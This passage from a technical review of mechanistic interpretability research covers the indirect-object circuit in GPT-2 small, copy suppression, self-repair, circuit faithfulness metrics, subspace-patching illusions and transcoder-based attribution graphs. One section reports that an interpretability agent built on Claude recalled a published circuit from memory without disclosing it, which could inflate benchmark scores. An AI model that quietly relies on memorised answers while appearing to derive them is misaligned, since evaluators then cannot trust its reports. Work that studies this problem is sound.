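The prediction was right, and the control rules out the extra sentence as the cause. But the model still gave the right name a higher probability in more than three quarters of the cases where both names were repeated. A procedure that only discards repeated names couldn't choose between them, so the model must be using other information too. The researchers noted that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, which their account doesn't cover. They also acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

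### Why two heads oppose the right answer

The negative name movers make the model worse at the task, so it is strange that training produced them. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text to look for an explanation.

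Their main example is "All's fair in love and". Partway through the network, the model predicts "love", which has already appeared in the sentence. Head 10.7 then attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, the head attends to that token and suppresses it.

The weights support this account. The test of the QK matrix used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the matrix gave the highest score to that same token. The OV matrix should lower the logit of the token the head attends to more than it lowers most others. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

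To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except copy suppression. They kept its response only to the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then compared the result with ablating the head's direct effect completely:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

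Each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The score is 0 if the reduced head changes the predictions as much as ablating it does, and 1 if it leaves them unchanged. The head scored 76.9%, which is high for a head's behaviour on general text, but the account doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will respond.

In the Mary-and-John sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the context, so head 10.7 suppresses it. This works against the correct answer here, but the head's suppression lowers the model's loss on general text. Removing the head's direct effect also changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which is consistent with hedging. This doesn't establish that the head formed because it hedges, and McDougall and colleagues leave that question open.

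Copy suppression also explains part of the model's resistance to damage. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and added up the resulting increases in later heads' contributions to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might make it less dependent on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that language models trained without dropout also compensate when an attention layer is missing, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

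When the name movers write "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary", whereas negative heads attend to it more. Without that output, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it. The signal they respond to is still unclear. Most backup heads barely changed when McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", which was the obvious candidate.

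The term "backup" may be misleading. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed these heads moving names in other text with nothing ablated. The heads also began moving names in this task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads might be able to do the same job, and that the earliest to do it also signals that it is done. Later heads would then do the job if the early ones were removed, and the model would not need a mechanism specifically for damage. Rushing and Nanda also note that induction and previous-token heads don't seem to have such substitutes.

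In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups contribute. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps sustain the model's preference for the correct name.

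The response is also specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered after they removed the name movers. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the average AUROC was 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether any head really switches on after the damage. They argue that the later heads already oppose the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, so they varied the strength of the name movers' signal instead. They used pairs of prompts with the names exchanged and set the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 to points on the line between their values on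 the two prompts. The position on this line is $\lambda$, which is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint, where the outputs favour neither name, and −1 at the value from the other prompt. They then fitted each later head's contribution to the right answer with a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma \lambda$$

A head that always responds in proportion to the name movers' signal should follow the line, whereas one that switches on only when they fail should contribute a constant amount until the signal is weak, and then rise. Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 followed the line, all with a negative $\gamma$, meaning that they contributed more as the name movers' signal weakened. For head 10.7, $\gamma$ was −0.89, so moving $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 raised its contribution by 0.89. The next strongest, backup head 11.2, had a $\gamma$ of only −0.13.

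Two of the other three heads, both backups, barely responded. The third, 11.10, had a curved response because it depends on 10.7 as well as on the name movers. When the researchers also controlled 10.7, 11.10's response became nearly straight.

These results are evidence against a sudden switch, as is Gong and colleagues' finding that removing more name movers steadily increased the backups' response. But the test used only five values of $\lambda$ in the range where the line applies, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves would fit too. Their account is convincing for head 10.7, where it agrees with copy suppression, but the backups' slopes are small, and two backups showed no reliable response.

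Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair also occurs on general text when single heads are removed from models in several families. They measured it as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

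Some of it involves no other head or MLP. Removing a head often shrinks the final residual stream, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller scale, $s'$ instead of $s$, and amplifies everything that remains. For a head with a direct effect $e$ on a logit $L$, and no later components to respond, the change is

$$\Delta L = \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big) L - \frac{s}{s'}\, e$$

With $L = 15$, $e = 0.5$ and a scale ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling isn't what mainly drives that growth.

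Self-repair makes a single ablation an unreliable measure of importance, as in the OR example. Rushing and Nanda think this is a smaller problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects, because most self-repair is incomplete and the important heads usually still stand out.

### The same heads in another task

If every task had its own circuit, explaining a model this way would take one investigation per task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether tasks share circuit components by studying a second task in the larger GPT-2 medium. One example prompt lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asks for the colour of the pencil.

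The name circuit also appears in GPT-2 medium, with similar groups of heads. Unlike in GPT-2 small, its negative head, 19.1, helps with the task, because it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the logit of the wrong name. Tracing the circuit for colours showed that, of the 32 heads among the most important 2% for either task, 25 were important for both.

Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to direct heads that copy from the context. The repeated word is the name to avoid in the name task and the item to look for in the colour task, where "pencil" appears in both the list and the question. In the colour circuit, three "content gatherer" heads carry this information from the question to the end of the prompt, replacing the name circuit's three inhibition heads and its negative head.

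GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active but gave no useful signal because they spread their attention over all the colours. When they forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours and promoted the right one more strongly, as they would in the name circuit.

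This is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and copying heads works outside the name task, but it isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. Both tasks require the model to copy one item from several, which makes reuse more likely. Merullo and colleagues point out that, in GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing a range of years with a later year has essentially no overlap with the name circuit.

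Later models may share the overall layout of the circuit. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the name task in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In five of the six models, removing a selected subspace of the activations at either the second mention of the subject or the end of the prompt left much of the ability to tell the names apart, but doing so at both positions reduced performance nearly to guessing. The S-inhibition heads connect these two positions in GPT-2 small. The result doesn't show that the other models use equivalent heads.

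### The prompts the model gets wrong

Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) that GPT-2 small solved only 79.7% of 300 prompts of this kind. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% and gave no range.

The different scoring rules probably explain most of the gap, although neither paper discusses it. Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names, so the model succeeded whenever "Mary" scored higher than "John", even if a third word scored higher than both. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the text and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. If the probabilities are 40% for "the", 30% for "Mary" and 1% for "John", the model succeeds by the original rule but fails by the newer one. The right name's average probability was 49%,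 so there could be many such cases.

Most of the failures came from prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the seven other objects. A plausible reason is that "the" often follows "the keys to" in ordinary English, as in "the keys to the house". If so, the model could still rank the right name above the wrong one, and the name circuit could be working normally. Comparing the two names' logits on the failed prompts would test this.

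Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for a cause of the failures by using a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features at layer 8 to compare each feature's activity on failed and successful prompts. The clearest difference was in feature 17,491, which was automatically labelled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failed prompts. One possible explanation was that the model had confused two meanings of "keys", which disrupted its choice of name.

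Their own checks didn't support that explanation. Removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the 45 "keys" prompts, but it lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier trained on the raw residual stream (AUROC 0.929) predicted failure as well as one using the 100 most relevant features (0.927). On new prompts generated with different random seeds, the model still failed on 75% to 93% of those with "the keys", but feature 17,491 was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five sets.

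## How far test scores support a claim about a circuit

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from one of several reasonable ways to test their circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind a faithfulness score. Researchers decide how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. They also decide whether to corrupt a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven published studies that Miller and colleagues compared had made the same six choices.

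### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. That test leaves every connection between two circuit heads intact, including those that aren't part of the hypothesis. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This is awkward because the edge test is closer to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Taking replacement values from one other prompt instead of an average over many tended to lower the scores, and ablating at every token position also lowered them. Some combinations of these methods gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

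The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives $4/4.1$, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In the real data, dividing first also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging first is more sensible because it stops prompts with tiny logit differences from dominating the score, but it hides how much the scores vary between prompts. The middle half of them spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others.

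Different ablations test different claims, so their scores can differ. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny compiled transformer, taken from Conmy and colleagues' tests, that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activation with one from another input, so it changes nothing, while zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros and destroys the information. The edge therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation.

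Conmy and colleagues treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one even when their search used resampling. Miller and colleagues changed the correct circuit to match the search and adapted two other methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the correct circuit perfectly, so the earlier poor results had come from the mismatch. Such a mismatch doesn't explain a score far above 100% on the test that best fits the hypothesis.

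### Six measurements instead of one

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem with CircuitKIT, a software library that reports six measurements. For the patching score, the library feeds corrupted activations into the edges outside the circuit, and for the ablation score, it removes the components outside the circuit. The other four measure whether new data give the same circuit, whether the circuit's score holds up under other kinds of corruption, whether the circuit beats random circuits of the same size, and whether it transfers to a related task.

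The table shows results for five search methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. The last column compares each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. Contextual decomposition tracks the relevant part of each activation forward through the network.

| Method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
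| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

EAP-GP has a perfect patching score and a poor ablation score, so either score alone would be misleading. Seth and colleagues present the last row as a faithful circuit unlike the published one, but the overlap covers only the 15 top components, and the circuits that earned the scores were probably much larger. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same sparsity setting kept 371 of 528 components. The published heads may therefore be in the circuit but lower in the ranking. Twelve of the 15 top components were MLPs, which is every MLP in GPT-2 small, and Wang and colleagues had kept all the MLPs intact.

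Circuits that keep most of the network can also score well without isolating anything. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for the name task in six model families. Patching scores were at least 0.91 in all six, but ablation scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. The Gemma circuit had a perfect patching score but did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size.

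Rankings of search methods also depend on the test. ACDC came last in the table partly because CircuitKIT had to convert its set of edges into a fixed number of components. Makou and colleagues compared the methods on edges, using a copying task in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters. In that test, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%.

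A conclusion about circuit size can reverse when a researcher changes the required level of faithfulness. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training two copies of GPT-2 small on the same text. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand harmful changes to its token embeddings. Both got more than 99% of the name prompts right. The table shows how many of EAP-IG's top-ranked edges each model needed to reach a given level of faithfulness.

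| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi counts a subgraph as a circuit only if it is at least 85% faithful, and concludes that adversarial training makes circuits smaller when the standard is high. A 70% threshold would have suggested the opposite. At 90% and 95%, circuits were smaller in all four adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks, and the same was true for another pair of models trained on a different corpus. But the edge counts are only upper limits on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, because a better ranking might need fewer edges. The ordinary model could have a compact circuit that looks large because EAP-IG ranks its last few important edges too low.

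### When the worse circuit scores higher

The problems so far arise when different tests disagree. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) asked whether a single faithfulness score can be higher for the worse of two circuits of equal size. They used four tasks with published circuits, including indirect object identification, and ran each search method 30 times per task on different samples of prompts.

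Everything depends on what "worse" means. For faithfulness, $F$, they took the KL divergence between the predictions of the model and the circuit on 100 prompts and reversed its sign, so that higher is better. For behaviour, $Q$, they used 100 new prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included. (In the task about years, $Q$ instead counted any later year as correct.) A pair of circuits $B$ and $W$ is misranked if

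$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They always used resample ablation to measure $Q$, and varied the ablation for $F$. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among circuits from the same method, and how many percentage points lower the wrongly chosen circuit's $Q$ was on average. Edge-SP is a learned mask.

| Method | Resample | Average loss, resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
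| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank slightly under half the pairs, because some pairs tie. Zero ablation was therefore not much better than chance at ranking one method's circuits.

The resampling figures look less alarming given how close the competitors' scores were. On the name task, for example, EAP-IG's circuits had an average $Q$ of 98%. Each held-out prompt had three runs with different replacement activations, so a loss of 1.1 points on this task is about three answers in 300. Some of these differences could be noise in $Q$.

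The two measures can also rank circuits differently. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.4. One circuit gives 0.48 and 0.52, and another gives 0.9 and 0.1. The first has the lower KL divergence from the model, 0.03 compared with 0.31, but it gives the wrong answer. If this happened often, Geng and colleagues would call the first circuit worse. $Q$ is also computed from an ablated network, so a higher $Q$ doesn't show that a circuit is closer to the real mechanism.

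Some failures are too large for these objections to explain. When the researchers made competing circuits by swapping components in and out of the published ones, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs on the year task, and the higher-ranked circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points. Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. Among the circuits from search methods, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave the worse circuit the better score in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

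Geng and colleagues suspected that the replaced activations disturb the remaining components, so a circuit can score higher because the disturbance affects it less. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits that differed by at least 0.5 points and stayed misranked on new prompts. They then restored the intact model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair. For 96 pairs, they found a selection that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts.

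Restoring most of the connections brings both circuits close to the intact model, so those corrections are not very surprising. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough for a correction. These cases are better evidence and suggest that a ranking can depend on one disturbed input, though they don't show that the input belongs in the circuit.

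### Many circuits or one mechanism

Researchers also get different circuits when they search with different inputs. Makou and colleagues tested whether this means the model uses different mechanisms. Their prompts had the form "A B C D … A B C", where the model should answer "D", and all the words in a prompt were about equally common in the training data. They ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

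The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different edges. Such differences are usually read as a sign of separate mechanisms, but here they are weak evidence that the model copies rare words differently. The circuits from one frequency band also worked on the others, and edges found in only one band helped on other bands too. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different edges. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

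Redundancy can explain why the resulting circuits look different. As in the OR example, ACDC may keep only one of two interchangeable routes, and a small difference in the data may determine which one. Each circuit then contains only part of the same redundant mechanism.

A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from memorised pairs when given another. Ablations had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the original test detected the difference. It could still have missed an advantage of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the original task. It also couldn't detect whether the same edge carries different features or acts at different token positions. The evidence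 for one mechanism therefore applies only to connections between whole heads and MLPs.

It is still unclear whether the circuits for the name task really differ between sentence templates. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and others (2026), who traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits formed families according to the template. The same name mover could receive quite different signals in different templates and still copy the name. Franco and others didn't test whether circuits from one family work on another, the test that removed the apparent differences in copying.

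### Effects through a dormant pathway

To find out what passes along a connection, researchers often patch one direction in an activation instead of the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can produce an effect along a path the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, and the rest of the network reads only the second. The first coordinate is 1 if the right name comes first in the sentence and −1 if it comes second. It tracks the feature but is disconnected, because nothing reads it. The second coordinate is dormant: it could change the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. Now take the direction halfway between them, $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, and patch along it from the activation $(1, 0)$ into $(-1, 0)$. The projections onto $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patched activation is

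$$(-1, 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, and the output changes with it. But copying the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$, which has no effect, so the first result alone is not enough to show that the component passes the name's position to the rest of the network.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction to carry the position signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. They looked for it at layer 8, both in the residual stream and among the 3,072 neurons of the MLP, which contributes little to the published circuit. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference, where 100% means to zero, and how often it reversed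 the answer.

| Patched | Reduction | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the residual stream has a similar effect to patching the whole activation. In the MLP, patching the direction has a large effect even though patching the whole activation has almost none, and most of that effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed.

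Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects correct directions. They use a toy network from Makelov et al. that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, so the correct direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector gives 20% of the full effect.

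That 20% comes from leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patched along the line that the connected part spans, which amounts to rescaling the vector to length 1. If the input changes by $d$, the hidden values change by $(d, 0, d)$, and the output then changes by

$$\frac{(d, 0, d)\cdot(0, 2, 1)}{\sqrt{5}} \times \frac{(0, 2, 1)\cdot(0, 2, 1)}{\sqrt{5}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{5}} \times \sqrt{5} = d$$

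This is the full effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger. The example doesn't support the test either, because the misleading direction in this network, $(1, 1, 0)$, has a connected part along the same line and so also passes. The test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output.

Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion". They argue that a good direction can have a disconnected part, because a model's activations normally vary in ways that the next layer ignores. They also regard a direction that reverses only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share this job, so one of them can matter without reversing the answer alone. The average logit difference is about 3.5, so reducing it by 46.7% lowers it by about 1.6, an effect that is hard to dismiss.

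The strongest evidence in this dispute is the patch of the whole MLP, because it doesn't depend on how anyone splits the direction. Its reduction of −8% means that the MLP as a whole doesn't pass on the position signal. The MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two communicating components. Comparing the direction with the whole component takes little compute, and a large mismatch is a good reason to doubt that the model keeps the feature in that direction.

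### Agents that have read the paper

Published circuits are also an obvious test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because researchers can compare the system's explanation with the published one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent was given the components of a known circuit and had to describe what each one does. It could run patching experiments, inspect attention patterns and write its own prompts. GPT-5 then judged which published description each answer matched. On six tasks, the agent did fairly well, and about as well as the same model given a fixed set of results all at once.

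The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the name circuit, without letting it run anything. Claude listed the heads by layer and number, with their roles. It got the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads right, but wrongly included head 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, so it had seen the answers too. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, so reading the transcripts would probably not have revealed this prior knowledge.

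To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was using the evidence. Below that level accuracy barely changed, either because the real pattern was still visible or because the agent filled the gaps from memory. Guessing is another shortcut. For a task about which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one without any experiments.

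The published answers can also be wrong, so an agent could lose marks for an accurate description. An earlier study labelled head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a published answer for comparison. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their QK matrices or their OV matrices should hardly change the model's predictions. They use the size of the change as a distance between heads, then score how well a proposed grouping fits these distances, from −1 to 1. For the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. An agent could still score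 well on this circuit by reciting the published groups, so the test is more useful for circuits that nobody has described yet. The test also checks only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

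## Circuits whose parts are features instead of heads and MLPs

A head is hard to describe partly because it may do different things in different texts. Head 5.5 in GPT-2 small continues repeated sequences, but in the name task it helps mark where "John" appeared before. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Circuit Tracing* that whole heads and MLPs play too many unrelated roles to be good units of explanation. MLPs are harder to describe than heads, because researchers can at least inspect a head's attention pattern. The published circuit for the name task does not explain what the MLPs do.

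Circuits can also be built from features instead of heads and MLPs. Each node is a feature active at one token, with its own directions in activation space, and each edge measures how much one feature raises or lowers another's activation. The directions identify what information the model uses, and the subgraph shows how that information leads to the output.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features but doesn't provide simple connections between them. A feature before an MLP still affects a feature after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, and the effect depends on what else is active. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the resulting circuits are either intractably large or fail to separate what happens on one input from what happens in general.

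A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. If $x$ is the input and $m$ the MLP's true output, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training reduces $\lVert m - \hat m \rVert^2$ plus a sparsity penalty on $z$. The equations are almost the same as for a sparse autoencoder, but the target is $m$ instead of $x$. A transcoder is really a wider MLP in which few neurons are active at once, and each of those neurons is a feature that reads along one direction and writes along another.

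Transcoders make the connections between layers simple. A feature with strength $z_s$ that writes along $d_s$ directly adds $z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$ to the input of a later feature that reads along $e_t$. Only $z_s$ depends on the prompt, because the weights fix the dot product. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

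Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer $l$ is

$$\hat m^{l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z^{k}$$

with biases omitted. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such transcoders gave a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version needed only features in layer 1, because those could write to all the later layers themselves. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

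### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction gives a model whose intermediate steps are easier to read. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's about 50% of the time. This test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. Small errors at one layer change the next layer's input, and they accumulate.

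To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model, store its attention patterns and the scale factors from layer normalisation, and hold both fixed. They also add an error term $m - \hat m$ to each reconstruction. For example, if an MLP writes $(2, 1)$ and the features reconstruct $(1.8, 0.7)$, the error term is $(0.2, 0.3)$.

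The local model's activations and output now match the original exactly. This is true by construction, however good or bad the features are, so the match isn't evidence that they capture the mechanism. The useful consequence is that the input to every feature is a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge weight is

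$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = z_s \sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t - 1} e_t^{\top} J_{l}\, d_s^{\,l}$$

Here $d_s^{\,l}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $l$, and $J_l$ is the matrix that carries this vector through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads to the position and layer where $t$ reads.

Suppose $s$ has strength 2 and writes $(1, 0)$ at one layer and $(0.5, 0.5)$ at the next, and $t$ reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$ at the same token. The written vectors add up to $(1.5, 0.5)$, whose dot product with $(0.6, 0.8)$ is 1.3, so the edge is $2 \times 1.3 = 2.6$. If $t$ is at a later token and the only connection is a head that gives the source token half its attention and copies the vectors unchanged, the edge is 1.3. Apart from constant biases, the edges into $t$ add up to its input, and $t$ is active if that input exceeds its threshold.

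### Pruning, and what the error terms hide

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning method takes the absolute values of the edge weights and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, $A^2$ gives the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence along all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

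If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 40% of the input to the output logit, that path has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The method keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Error terms have effects but no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much is lost this way with two scores. The completeness score is the share of nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. In one graph they give as representative, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. Replacement is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input is accounted for at each of two steps, only 64% of the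 influence can be traced back through both.

Using a separate transcoder for each layer gave almost the same completeness on that prompt, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Pruning lowers completeness further. On another prompt, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 137 nodes gave 0.83.

Error terms can hide nearly all of the model's computation on unusual text. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

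### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or directly through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

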